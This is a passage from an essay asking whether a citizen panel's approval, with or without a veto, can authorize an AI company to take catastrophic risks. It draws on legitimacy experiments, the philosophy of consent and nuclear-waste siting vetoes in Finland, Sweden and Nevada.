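A smaller part of the study is more relevant to premise 4. Fourteen managers answered the same questions and rated managers' disregard at 2.50, somewhat higher than the employees did (*p* = 0.043). If the managers were right, employees were giving the consultation more credit than it deserved. Fourteen managers in one organisation are weak evidence, but de Vries and her colleagues also argue more generally that a manager who never intends to listen can gain all the usual benefits of consulting, as long as the staff don't notice.

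Some people will therefore be wrong about whether they have been ignored, either suspecting a sham where there is none or trusting a process that deserved suspicion. This may be one reason why the wider evidence is mixed. In *When Voice Matters*, Bashshur and Oc reviewed the literature on voice in organisations, which runs to more than 1,000 studies. They call it an oversimplification to think that voice leads to good outcomes, because its effects differ between individuals, groups and organisations, and between outcomes such as job satisfaction and group harmony.

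### How people judge decisions they took no part in

Most citizens will never sit on a panel, so premise 4 depends on how they judge a decision from outside. Much of the evidence comes from a group of Swedish political scientists. In *Which Decision-Making Arrangements Generate the Strongest Legitimacy Beliefs?* (2012), Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson reported a field experiment that randomly varied how high school classes reached a decision and then measured how legitimate the students thought it was. Legitimacy ratings were highest when the students voted directly, which the researchers attributed to personal involvement.

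A lay panel can't offer most people that kind of involvement. If 100 citizens can veto a new AI system, everyone else still leaves the decision to someone else. A veto might make the panel's approval more legitimate without increasing perceived legitimacy the way casting a vote does.

The group later brought together 28 experiments in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) and found that people's acceptance of a decision depended far more on whether they got the result they wanted than on how the decision was made. In some experiments, participants read a short invented story. In one story, either a school agency's experts or citizens in a referendum had decided for or against banning religious symbols in local schools. In the field experiments, school classes received an average of about $290 and had to choose between giving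 it to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party.

In two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability* (2017), Sveinung Arnesen also found that people whose side won thought the decision much more acceptable than people whose side lost.

This result is compatible with an older finding that appears to contradict it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed 45 samples in *An integrative framework* and found that a fair procedure matters more to people when the result is bad for them. In a hypothetical example on a seven-point scale of acceptance, winners average 6.0 after a fair procedure and 5.8 after an unfair one, while losers average 3.5 and 2.9. The fair procedure raises acceptance by 0.6 points among losers and only 0.2 among winners, but winning raises it by at least 2.5 points under either procedure.

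This makes premise 4 less plausible for some people than for others. People who want a new AI system will be happy to hear that a panel approved it and have little reason to ask what the panel could have done. Those who fear the system are the losers when it is approved, and losers pay the most attention to procedure, so they are the most likely to find out that the panel had no veto. They are also the people a company would most want to reassure. There may be many of them, since more than half of Americans in recent polls thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The approval could still work on people with no firm opinion, though none of these experiments studied them separately.

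Two experiments have tested lay panels more directly. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere report an online survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. "Minipublic" is a common academic name for a lay panel. The experiment compared a decision by elected representatives alone with decisions in which a panel had first given advice. Compared with having no panel, political support was higher when the government fully adopted the panel's advice and lower when it didn't adopt it.

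The government had the same power over the panel in both cases and only its response differed, so onlookers apparently judged the consultation by that response. This supports the view that a panel's lack of power reduces support only a little when its convenor follows the advice, and much more when the convenor rejects it. It also means that an advisory panel can put some pressure on a government, because ignoring its advice reduces support.

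The other experiment is more favourable to panels overall. Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova report in *Scaling Up?* (2024) that involving a lay panel can raise the perceived legitimacy of political decisions among citizens who did not take part. Defenders and critics of advisory panels can both use this finding, because it concerns only what people believe. Defenders will see panels as a way to restore trust in government, while critics will see an example of premise 4, at least if people would have believed the same about a panel that could change nothing.

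A convenor that rejects a panel's advice may not limit the damage by explaining why. In a Finnish survey experiment about a proposal to parliament on euthanasia, giving reasons did not make the decision seem more legitimate, and may have widened the gap between people who liked the result and people who didn't. One experiment on one emotive issue doesn't show that explanations are useless, and there are good grounds besides popularity for the Gunning principles to require reasons. But a company that overruled its panel on a catastrophic risk probably couldn't rely on a well-written explanation to regain people's support.

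### Yes or no, with or without a veto

The findings are consistent with each other once we separate the panel's answer from its power. In the table, the convenor wants the project to go ahead.

| | The panel has a veto | The panel has no veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The panel says yes** | The project goes ahead, and the approval probably reassures people. *Inference.* | The project goes ahead, and nothing in the result reveals that the panel was powerless. *Partly tested:* van Dijk and Lefevere found higher support when a government adopted a panel's advice. |
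| **The panel says no** | The project stops. People who wanted it are disappointed and probably accept the result less readily. *Inference*, from the experiments on winning and losing. | The project goes ahead against the panel's advice, and everyone can see that the panel was powerless. *Tested* for governments: van Dijk and Lefevere found lower support than with no panel at all. |

When a citizen panel approves a project, the project goes ahead whether or not the panel has a veto, and newspaper readers see the same 100 people reach the same verdict over the same four weekends. When the panel refuses, the project stops only if the panel has a veto. The public can therefore see whether a panel had power only after a refusal. If most people judge panels by results, approval from a panel without a veto should reassure them about as much as approval from a panel with one.

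That conclusion is still an inference, because none of these experiments showed onlookers the same approval from a panel while varying whether the panel had a veto. The Belgian experiment compared advice that a government followed with advice that it rejected. Lind and Menke varied power or timing, but they asked the people who had spoken. Those people knew from experience how much influence they had, whereas an onlooker might never hear about the panel's powers or might read about them only at the end of a news story.

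Even the best-tested condition for a panel's yes doesn't quite match the case in premise 4. A government that adopts a panel's recommendations seems to have conceded something to citizens, whereas a company has conceded nothing when its panel approves a release it already wanted. A suspicious onlooker might give the company less credit, so the Belgian result could overstate how reassuring the panel's approval would be.

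Premise 4, that people would treat approval as *authorization*, is also a stronger claim than the experiments tested. Researchers asked whether a procedure was fair, whether people accepted a decision, or whether they supported the political system. Someone could think that a company had treated its panel decently, and even decide not to protest, while still denying that the company had any right to impose the risk. People also accept decisions because they are tired or see no alternative. The experiments give good reason to expect that approval without power would reassure people somewhat, but much less reason to think that the public would mistake it for permission.

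Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by telling several thousand people about an AI company that plans to release a system with a small chance of causing a catastrophe. One randomly chosen group would hear only about the plan. Three others would also hear that a panel of 100 citizens had approved it. The first of these would learn nothing about the panel's powers, the second would learn that it could have stopped the release, and the third that the company would have gone ahead regardless. Everyone would then say how worried they were, whether the company had a right to proceed, and whether "the public has agreed to this risk" was a fair description.

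If the group that heard nothing about the panel's powers answered like the group that heard about a veto, people would be assuming a power that the panel may not have, and a clear statement of its powers might correct the mistake. If the group that knew the panel was powerless also answered this way, premise 4 would be much stronger, because even an honest company would appear to have more permission than it did.

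Such a test would need to cover companies and large risks, since most existing experiments concern pay, school decisions or ordinary public policy. A class that loses a vote about $290, for example, only gives up a party. When their lives are at stake, people might examine a panel's powers more carefully, or they might be more eager for reassurance. Voters can also remove a government that ignores its panel, but not a company's directors.

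The Belgian result shows why a company might still choose a powerless panel even when overruling it would reduce public acceptance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a published approval raises the share of people who accept a release by 6 percentage points, and overruling a published refusal lowers it by 12. The company gains on average if the chance of approval is above two-thirds. If a narrow question and a favourable briefing raise that chance to 90%, the average gain is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 12, or 4.2 points. The example shows that the backlash deters a company only if a refusal is reasonably likely and the company can't keep it secret.

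## Whether consent requires the power to refuse

The experiments measured what people believe about decisions and couldn't show whether a company with a panel's approval has the right to go ahead. If premise 2 is true, the approval gives the company that right only if a refusal would have had effect. If premise 1 is false, the company may never have needed the approval. Philosophers have tested ideas like these on small invented cases, two of which begin with a man waking up somewhere he didn't choose to go.

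### What a yes changes

According to Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, nearly everyone, philosophers included, accepts that valid consent can make an impermissible act permissible. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) argues that someone who consents gives another person a special right to act in an area where normally only she is free to act, and takes on an obligation not to interfere when he uses that right. She does both by expressing her intention to do them, so nobody can consent by accident. One of his examples is letting a friend handle your financial affairs.

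Consent is usually valid only if the person giving it is competent, informed and acting voluntarily. These conditions are most familiar from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that during the twentieth century, the idea that the doctor knows best gave way to the idea that patients should be in charge of their own care. A young child isn't competent to agree to an operation. An adult isn't informed if she hasn't heard that the operation might paralyse her, and she isn't acting voluntarily if she agrees because her family has threatened her.

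Members of a well-run panel are competent adults, and nobody has threatened them. It is harder to be sure that they are informed, partly because "risk" has several meanings. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several, including the unwanted event itself, its cause, its probability, and its statistical expectation value (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability). A 1% chance that an AI system kills all 8 billion people alive is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a member who has heard only the 1% figure may not realise what she is accepting.

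None of the usual conditions for consent requires that a refusal would have worked. Voluntariness comes closest, since people often agree to something because they can't see a way to avoid it. The dispute over premise 2 is largely about whether people can agree to something voluntarily, in the sense consent requires, when they couldn't have avoided it.

### A sleeping passenger and a silent board

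David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, attacked the theory that people consent to a government by living under it when they could leave. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave his country. Hume compared this theory to saying that a man consents to the authority of a ship's master by staying on board, when others carried him aboard asleep and he would have to leap into the ocean and die to leave. The comparison fits a catastrophic risk from AI even better, because the peasant could in principle emigrate, while people could not escape such a risk by moving.

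Hume also held that, in general, we can infer consent from what someone does only "where a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". This requires the person to believe he has a choice. He could meet this condition even if a refusal would in fact have failed.

Simmons worked out more fully when silence counts as consent. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks for objections and hears none. The members have consented, because their silence meets five conditions:

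- They are awake, they know what is happening, and they know that the situation calls for their consent.
- They have a reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it.
- They know when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

If the chairman had asked objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, he could have learned nothing from their silence. Their silence could still count as consent if they were only nervous about speaking up, or afraid that he might refuse them a lift to the station. Hume's passenger does not meet the last condition.

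Nearly any attempt to infer consent to frontier AI from the public's silence also fails, though for different reasons. Nobody gave the public a period for objections, told people when it ended, or explained to most of the world how to object. A company therefore can't establish consent by arguing that voters have known about its plans for years and haven't stopped it. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik, 2022) proposes a looser account, in which tacit consent is the absence of active dissent and helps to make a political system legitimate. Extending this account from governments to AI companies would be a stretch. It would also help the companies little at present, because their own employees are actively dissenting by resigning in protest.

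Simmons's conditions give less support to premise 2 than they may seem to. They guarantee the board members a fair chance to object, but not that an objection would succeed, since the chairman might have outvoted a lone objector. The conditions are also meant to establish when silence counts as consent, and Simmons says they need not hold if the person confirms that she meant her silence that way. A panel that votes yes and publishes its reasons has not been silent. Hume and Simmons show that we can't infer consent from inaction when acting was impossible or ruinous. But when someone explicitly says yes, even though her refusal would have failed, intuitions begin to favour the view that consent doesn't require the power to refuse.

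### A locked room and an unnecessary invitation

John Locke described a man who is taken, while asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see. The door is locked from the outside, but he wakes up and stays willingly. Locke thought that the man stayed voluntarily even though he wasn't free to leave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, some commentators object that the man's wish to stay can't be what keeps him there, since the locked door would have done so anyway. A possible reply is that his staying has two causes, either of which would have been enough. If the reply works and consent only has to be voluntary, a person can consent to something she could not have prevented.

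Harry Frankfurt made a similar argument about blame in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and will force him to if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to act. Jones could not have avoided doing it, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had never existed. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to do otherwise excuses a person only if that is why he acted.

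Locke was writing about voluntary action and Frankfurt about responsibility, and neither is quite the same as consent. Locke's man is happy in the room, but that doesn't give anyone permission to lock him in. If he later found out about the lock, he could complain about it without taking back what he said about the company. Wanting something to happen is different from giving someone the right to make it happen, so a panel that likes a new AI system hasn't thereby authorized its release.

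An ordinary invitation tests premise 2 more directly. Ana sees Ben on her doorstep and warmly invites him in. She doesn't know that he had decided to enter whatever she said, and that he is strong enough to push past her. Ben isn't trespassing. It would be strange if a plan he never had to carry out invalidated Ana's invitation. She consented even though refusing would not have kept him out, so consent does not require a veto in the sense of a power that would have stopped the act.

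Renzo (2022) argues that philosophers have focused too much on the person who gives consent and too little on the person who receives it, and distinguishes "full-blooded" from "defective" consent. Such a distinction could explain why something still seems wrong with the visit. Ben treated Ana's answer as a formality, and she could reasonably resent that even if she conceded that she let him in.

### Stopping an act and leaving it forbidden

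Ana's consent counts because Ben would have had no right to enter if she had refused. She lacked the strength to stop him, but he would have been trespassing if he had pushed past her. Strong doors and police officers help protect her right to refuse, but they are not its source. If the right depended on the power to keep people out, a frail person could never invite in anyone stronger than herself.

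If Ben instead says at the door, "I'm coming in whatever you say. Is that all right?" and Ana answers "yes, fine" because she sees no point in arguing, her yes doesn't permit his entry, although her refusal would still have left it forbidden. Simmons would say that she never intended to give Ben a right to enter. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* quotes the philosopher Raz's 1986 definition, which is based on belief instead of intention. It defines consent as behaviour undertaken in the belief that it will change another person's "normative situation", meaning what that person has a right or a duty to do. If Ana thinks she is only telling Ben that she won't resist, she hasn't consented on either definition.

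Consent seems possible even for someone who knows that refusing is useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* describe a related worry, that a person can't decide against doing what she believes is impossible, just as nobody decides not to jump over a house. They reply on Locke's behalf that the man in the room doesn't know he is locked in. Ana does know that a refusal would fail, but that need not be why she says yes. She might have hoped all week that Ben would visit, and might answer his threat with "You needn't have said that, I want you here." As in Frankfurt's account of blame, her consent depends on whether the lack of an alternative was the reason for her answer.

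Resigned consent can still matter morally. Dougherty argues that some consent makes a wrongful act less serious without making it permissible. If Ana gives in on the condition that Ben takes off his muddy boots, and he does, he wrongs her less than if he had ignored her altogether.

| Case | Would a no have stopped the act? | Would a no have left it forbidden? | Was futility the reason for the yes? | Does the yes permit the act? |
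| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A patient agrees to surgery at a well-run hospital | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ana invites Ben in, unaware that he would have come in anyway | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ben says he is coming in regardless, and Ana gives way | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben asks whether Ana minds the colour he is painting his own kitchen | No | No | No | He already had the right |

Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that a refusal must be able to stop the project. A more careful version could still be true. On that version, a panel's approval authorizes a risk only if the panel was entitled to refuse, so that going ahead after a refusal would have been forbidden, and only if the members' reason for approving wasn't that they thought refusing was pointless.

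This version settles what counts as an "effect". A company refused under Landemore's or Frazier's scheme would lose some of its reputation or its federal contracts, but it would not be forbidden to proceed. Similarly, a shop that opens on Sundays may lose its religious customers, but they have no right to close it. Bad publicity would show that the panel had authority only if the public were angry because the company had taken a decision that belonged to the panel. By contrast, a panel with a legal right to refuse could authorize a release even if the regulator was too weak to enforce a refusal. A veto that another body can override could also be enough, because the project stays forbidden until that body overrides it.

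To match, Premise 3 has to claim that the panels on offer aren't entitled to refuse. Ana has a right over her house whether or not Ben admits it, but 100 people chosen by lottery have no natural right over everyone else's safety, so somebody has to give them one. A company could give them a real veto by promising to obey their refusal, and it would then be wrong for the company to break the promise. But it can't give them the right to *accept* a risk for the rest of the population, because it never had that right.

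### A panel that knows its answer won't matter

When a company tells a panel that it will deploy a system whatever the panel decides, it is telling the members that the decision isn't theirs. They can still give an honest opinion, and some may sincerely accept the risk to themselves, but they can't sensibly regard their vote as giving the company permission. An observer also can't tell how many of them voted yes out of resignation.

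Announcing the outcome in advance can also make the approval weaker evidence of what citizens think. Suppose a company says it will release its system regardless of the vote, but will pay for independent monitoring if a panel of 100 citizens approves. Thirty members find the risk acceptable and vote yes. Another 45 would stop the release if they could, but vote yes to get the monitoring. The remaining 25 vote no. The company can truthfully announce that 75% of the panel approved, although 70% wanted to stop the release. The 45 reluctant members voted reasonably, because the monitoring may have been all they could achieve.

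A convenor could avoid most of this confusion by also asking members whether they would accept the release if their refusal would stop it. In the example, only 30 would say yes. If the convenor won't ask, the members can ask themselves and publish the answer in their report.

A company might instead hide its intention and let the panel think the decision was open. Its members would then be in a similar position to Ana in the first version of Ben's visit, but only if they were entitled to refuse. If a law had given them that right, the company's secret plan to break the law wouldn't invalidate their consent. If nobody had given them that right, they would have wrongly believed they had the power to refuse. The company would also have hidden the most important fact about the exercise from them, so it would be hard to call their approval informed.

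### Whether a panel can say yes for other people

Even consent that meets every condition normally covers only the person who gives it. Simmons thinks this is much of the appeal of basing government on consent, because nobody can commit someone else to a government. But a government that needed every citizen's agreement could never get it. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau let a majority choose the government, and on Simmons's more generous reading they did so because everyone had first agreed to accept the majority's choice. Later generations supposedly give their own consent by living in the country. As Simmons points out, this seems to imply that people who live under tyrannies consent to them too.

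He also mentions a solution that the classic theorists apparently never tried, which is to treat a government as legitimate only with respect to the citizens who have consented to it. That might work for a club or a tax, but it can't work for a catastrophic risk from AI, because nobody can confine a catastrophe to the people who accepted the risk.

Hume pointed out that in the revolution of 1688, the most celebrated English example of government by agreement, a majority of 700 men changed the succession to the throne for nearly 10 million people. He didn't doubt that most of the 10 million were happy with the change, but he asked, "was the matter left, in the least, to their choice?" People can agree with a decision without having made it, and a panel of 100 would decide for far more people.

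Advocates of lay panels usually answer that the members are representatives. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin showed in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that the word covers several relationships. A person can *stand for* others by resembling them, as a sample resembles a population, or others can *authorize* her to act, so that her decisions commit them. Pitkin noted that people who think of a legislature as a mirror of the nation tend to pay more attention to who sits in it than to what it does. Selection by lot produces representatives who stand for the population. Their views are therefore good evidence of what other people think, but resembling people doesn't show that one has their authorization. Even an identical twin can't consent to surgery on her sister's behalf just because they are alike.

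Citizens' assemblies also often resemble the public imperfectly. In a symposium on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, Christopher Achen points out that about 80% of the people drawn for an Icelandic assembly declined to take part, as did well over 90% in Canada and the Netherlands. Well-educated people had more than double their proportional share of places in British Columbia, Ontario and the Netherlands. Organisers can correct for education when they choose among volunteers, but correcting for whatever makes someone volunteer is harder.

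Many members don't think of themselves as speaking for the public anyway. Ethan Leib notes in the same symposium that 35% of the members of the French climate convention said they spoke only in their own name. Of the 150 members, 22 said they spoke for the public, 25 for people like themselves, and 24 for a cause. Leib would have members take an oath, as jurors do. This might change how they see their role, but it wouldn't mean that the public had given them any power.

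### Blind deference and choosing by lot

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks that giving lay panels real power would make matters worse. Lafont says people defer *blindly* when they have no reason to expect someone else's decisions to match those they would make themselves if they had the relevant information. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) compares this to choosing a candidate by tossing a coin. She doesn't object to all delegation. Someone who votes for a politician because they share the same values isn't deferring blindly, even if the voter knows nothing about monetary policy.

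Lafont argues that panel members' being ordinary people like the rest of us is not enough reason to trust them, because a panel that mirrors a divided population must include people who disagree with you as well as people who agree. If it splits 60 to 40, you have no more reason to assume that the 60 share your values than that the 40 do. Even if everyone freely agreed to accept the panel's decisions, citizens would not be governing themselves. The same would be true if they freely handed all political decisions to a dictator and kept the right to change their minds later, since they would not be governing themselves in the meantime.

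Lafont's claim about the 60 and the 40 seems too strong. If the panel mirrors what the population would think after studying the question, about 60% of the population would side with the majority. A citizen with no idea which side she would take should therefore put her chance of agreeing with the majority at about 60%. Lafont half concedes this when she discusses a mathematical result, brought up by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, that under certain conditions majority rule gets individuals what they want more often than any other rule does. She accepts that a citizen who defers to majorities for this reason isn't deferring blindly.

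But this is only a partial defense of the panel. Someone with unusual religious or moral convictions knows that she isn't typical, and may expect to lose. And a 60% chance that a person would have agreed to a risk of death is a weak justification for exposing her to it. The surgeon in the earlier example still had to ask the next patient, even though there was a 95% chance that the patient would agree.

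Landemore prefers choosing lawmakers at random to electing them. She defends representation by lot partly by pointing to ancient Athens, which filled most political offices without elections. Daniela Cammack, a sympathetic critic of her book, confirms that the Athenians described councillors and judges chosen by lot as acting "on behalf of" the whole city.

In Mansbridge's symposium, however, Landemore doesn't claim that a lottery is enough. Peter Stone had objected that her system leaves no important place for the people to act as a body. She rejected this as a distortion and replied that mass referendums are necessary for the legitimacy of the whole system. On this view, the lottery chooses who will decide, and a popular vote gives them the authority to do it. The vote matters, Cammack explains, because we can infer that those who stayed away were content to leave the decision to others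 only if everyone who wanted to take part could have done so. Most people who would like to be on a panel never get the chance, so we can't infer this from their absence. Simmons's board members could all have objected, which is why their silence counted as consent.

Landemore and Lafont therefore have less to disagree about when a company or government sets up a panel without a popular vote. Landemore's argument for referendums and Lafont's argument against blind deference are both reasons not to treat the panel's approval as the public's. They would disagree about a panel that voters had created by referendum and given the right to refuse. Lafont would still object that the voters had no control over its decisions. She prefers panels that provoke and inform a wider public debate.

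Lafont's standard may be too demanding for modern societies. In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a commentary on her book, Thomas Christiano observes that people disagree very widely in good faith and that busy citizens often know little about politics. Under those conditions, people have to live with many decisions they wouldn't have made. A trial jury decides a case for the whole community, most of which never hears the evidence. It has this power because the law grants it and a judge supervises its use, and nobody thinks the public has personally consented to each verdict.

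A panel could have delegated power of the same kind. If a legislature or a referendum had given it the right to decide whether a company may take a certain risk, its approval could authorize the company. Saying that the public had *consented* would still be misleading, because most people would have done nothing. Under legal rules on indigenous peoples, a community can consent, but it does so through its own institutions, and a panel of strangers is not one of them.

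Lafont's objection also has more force against a panel's approval than against its refusal. Both require other people to accept a decision they didn't make, but only an approval exposes them to a new risk. This difference isn't decisive, since a refusal could deprive them of a medicine that would have saved their lives. But it suggests that a panel needs less authority to block a risk than to approve one, and that it would be reasonable to require a panel's approval without treating it as sufficient.

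### People outside the country and people not yet born

A catastrophe could kill people who had no part in any national decision. About 96% of the world's population lives outside the United States, so neither an American panel nor Congress would represent most of the people at risk. Hume made a similar observation about Athens, where fewer than a tenth of the people who had to obey the laws ever voted on them, counting women, slaves and foreigners.

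Democratic theorists disagree about who should have a say in such cases. Some would include everyone *subjected* to a decision, meaning those who must obey it, while others would include everyone *affected* by it. A farmer in Kenya doesn't have to obey an American licence for an AI system, but she might die because of it. Lafont argues that democracy can grow beyond the state without adopting the "affected" standard. Landemore's answer is a plan that ends in a global assembly. The assembly would represent the right population, but no world legislature or global referendum exists that could authorize it.

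Future people can't vote in a referendum or decline an invitation. Hume pointed out that the theory of an original contract has to let fathers consent for their most distant descendants, which he said republican writers would never allow. If imposing a risk always required the consent of everyone exposed to it, nobody could build a nuclear waste store that would outlast the people then alive. Someone has to decide for future people either way, because stopping a technology also changes the world they will live in. These decision-makers are at best trustees for future generations, and a trustee's authority depends much more on how well she looks after their interests than on their consent.

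### Whether the risk needs anyone's permission

The same difficulty arises with everyday risks such as driving, because one person's refusal could block any of them. If a project puts a tiny risk on a million people, and each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of refusing, the probability that nobody refuses is 0.99999 to the millionth power, or about 1 in 22,000.

Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that the medical model doesn't carry over to engineering or town planning because informed consent gives each patient a veto, and it isn't realistic to give one to everybody whom a bridge or factory might affect. Often nobody can say exactly who those people are. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, likewise calls scale one of the most prominent differences between medicine and technology, since medicine typically deals with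 one patient at a time. Another of Hansson's objections, which applies directly to lay panels, is that people giving informed consent accept or reject a plan that others have prepared, when they should have helped prepare it.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk. He allows exceptions only when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can pass this test, because you and I endanger each other on the road and both benefit from living in a society with cars and ambulances.

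Under Hansson's test, individual consent is unnecessary, but the company does not decide what is fair. Frontier AI would have trouble passing this test at present. A few companies create the risk, and almost nobody else can impose a comparable risk on them. The benefits could be very large, and defenders of the companies can argue that cures and cheaper goods would reach nearly everyone. But people who expect to gain from a technology may still object to the amount of danger, or to the speed, if a slower route would bring most of the same benefits.

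Elected governments usually judge whether a risk is acceptable. A parliament doesn't ask each resident for permission to license a nuclear power station, and most people think it may license the station even if those who voted for the losing side object. On one common view, the losers have to accept the result because they had an equal say in it and can try to reverse it later. Hume took a partly similar position. He called the people's consent the best foundation a government could have, but thought it so rare that there must be some other foundation as well.

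If this is right, premise 1 is false as a claim about consent but remains plausible as a claim about authorization. A legislature could authorize a frontier AI system for its own citizens without a panel or anyone's individual agreement. But a majority can't make it permissible to sacrifice a minority, and the chance to reverse a decision at the next election doesn't help the people it has killed. A legislature would therefore need better reasons and more agreement to approve a catastrophic risk than to approve a bypass. Its approval also wouldn't cover people in other countries, such as the farmer in Kenya.

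In a free country, people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, which is a sensible rule for most businesses. A bakery doesn't ask parliament before it tries a new recipe, and customers can sue if the bread makes them ill. An AI company might cite the same rule to argue that it doesn't need a licence. But the threat of a lawsuit protects the public only if people survive to sue and the company can pay. An AI system that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue. If a system caused 10 million deaths and a court set damages at $10 million for each, the company would owe $100 trillion, a hundred times the value of a company worth $1 trillion.

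## Vetoes that communities have held over nuclear waste and land projects

Lawmakers and courts have sometimes given the people near a dangerous project the power to refuse it, in addition to the right to sue afterwards. A Finnish municipality can stop a nuclear repository, a deep underground store meant to hold spent reactor fuel permanently. Some indigenous peoples can stop a large mine on their land, at least in principle. Unlike the South Australian jury, which could only advise, these communities could issue a refusal that others had to respect or formally set aside.

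The powers range from a refusal that nobody can override without changing the law to a right to be heard by the government, which may then go ahead anyway.

| Power | Who held it | When they could use it | Who could override it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland's municipal veto | Eurajoki's council | Before the government's decision in principle | Nobody | Yes in 2000 |
| Consent under *Saramaka v Suriname* | The Saramaka people | Before a large project with a major impact on their territory | Nobody, on the court's wording | Suriname was slow to comply |
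| Britain's siting policy up to 2013 | County and district councils | At each stage of the search | Nobody, but no statute guaranteed it | Cumbria refused in 2013 |
| A Canadian company's promise | Saugeen Ojibway Nation | Before construction | The company, by breaking its word | No in 2020, and the company gave up |
| Sweden's municipal veto | The councils of Oskarshamn and Östhammar | Before the government's ruling | The government, under strict conditions | Yes in 2018 and 2020 |
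| Nevada's notice of disapproval | The governor or legislature | Within 60 days of the president's recommendation | A simple majority in each house of Congress | Overridden in 2002, but nobody built the repository |
| Canada's duty to consult | Indigenous groups with a claim to the land | Before a government decision that might harm their rights | The government, once it has consulted properly | Varies by case |

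### Eurajoki's yes

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 bars the government from declaring a nuclear facility to be in the overall interest of society unless the host municipality is in favour. In May 1999 Posiva, a company owned by two nuclear power producers, applied to build a repository at Olkiluoto in Eurajoki, where much of the country's spent fuel already sat in pools beside the reactors.

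The Finnish government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2000) describes the steps that preceded the decision. Posiva wrote a report on the project, the trade ministry checked it, and Posiva delivered it to every household in Eurajoki and the neighbouring municipalities. The process also included a public hearing in November 1999 and a preliminary assessment by the nuclear safety regulator. Eurajoki's council voted in favour in January 2000, by 20 votes to 7. Parliament ratified the government's decision in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3, according to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*.

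The government allowed Posiva to bury about 4,000 tonnes of uranium, enough for the existing reactors. Posiva had first asked for up to 9,000 tonnes but later narrowed its request. Fuel from a new reactor would need a separate decision, and the approval would lapse if Posiva didn't apply for a construction licence within 15 years.

In 1993 Eurajoki's council resolved to keep any final disposal of high-level waste out of the municipality. But two years later it signed a cooperation agreement with TVO, the company that runs the Olkiluoto reactors, and from 1998 a working party of the municipality and the companies met 21 times to discuss terms. The resulting package included a loan for a new home for the elderly. Researchers couldn't read the minutes until after a court ruling in 2006, so although every household received a technical report, residents could see little of the bargaining over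 their council's vote.

Posiva had studied four sites and found all of them geologically suitable, so it chose largely on local acceptance and cost. This makes it hard to tell how much the veto changed Eurajoki's position and how much it led Posiva to pick a place likely to agree.

### Sweden's veto and its exception

In the early 1990s SKB, the Swedish reactor owners' waste company, wrote to every municipality in the country looking for volunteers. Two small northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, allowed feasibility studies but voted against going further in local referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007) describes how SKB turned to communities that already hosted nuclear facilities.

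SKB eventually proposed a repository at Forsmark, in Östhammar, and a plant in Oskarshamn to seal the fuel in copper canisters. The government needed the consent of both councils. Östhammar Municipality's *Kallelse och ärendelista kommunfullmäktige 13 oktober 2020* (2020) explains that the government may override a refusal only if the project is exceptionally urgent for the nation and no suitable alternative exists. A municipality's refusal is therefore most secure when the developer has a suitable alternative.

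Oskarshamn said yes in June 2018. Östhammar's council voted 38 to 7, with three abstentions, in October 2020 to accept a final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark, according to Östhammar Municipality's *Östhammars kommun säger ja till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle i Forsmark*. Some councillors asked why they had to vote before the government had requested their opinion and before the authorities had reviewed new results on copper corrosion. The vice mayor replied that there would always be new research and that the council relied on the radiation safety regulator to judge it.

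*Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* (2020), by MKG, a watchdog that Swedish environmental groups set up, calls the council's decision "an unreserved yes". A group of residents appealed to the Uppsala Administrative Court (2021), objecting that the municipality had renounced its veto. Their concern about timing had merit, since a council that can refuse only once has little leverage after it agrees. But the council's decision matched its voters' views. In a poll earlier in 2020, 82% of respondents favoured the plan, according to the UK government's *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*.

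The government approved the repository in January 2022, and the environmental court granted its permit in October 2024 (Nacka District Court, *Mark- och miljödomstolen ger tillstånd till ett slutförvar för använt kärnbränsle*, 2024). Because both councils agreed, it is not known whether a Swedish government would override a council's refusal of a repository.

### Nevada and an easy override

The United States gave the host state a veto that was much easier to override. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a state could file a notice of disapproval after the president recommended a site. Congress could then override the notice by a simple majority in each house, without having to show that the project was urgent or that other sites were unsuitable.

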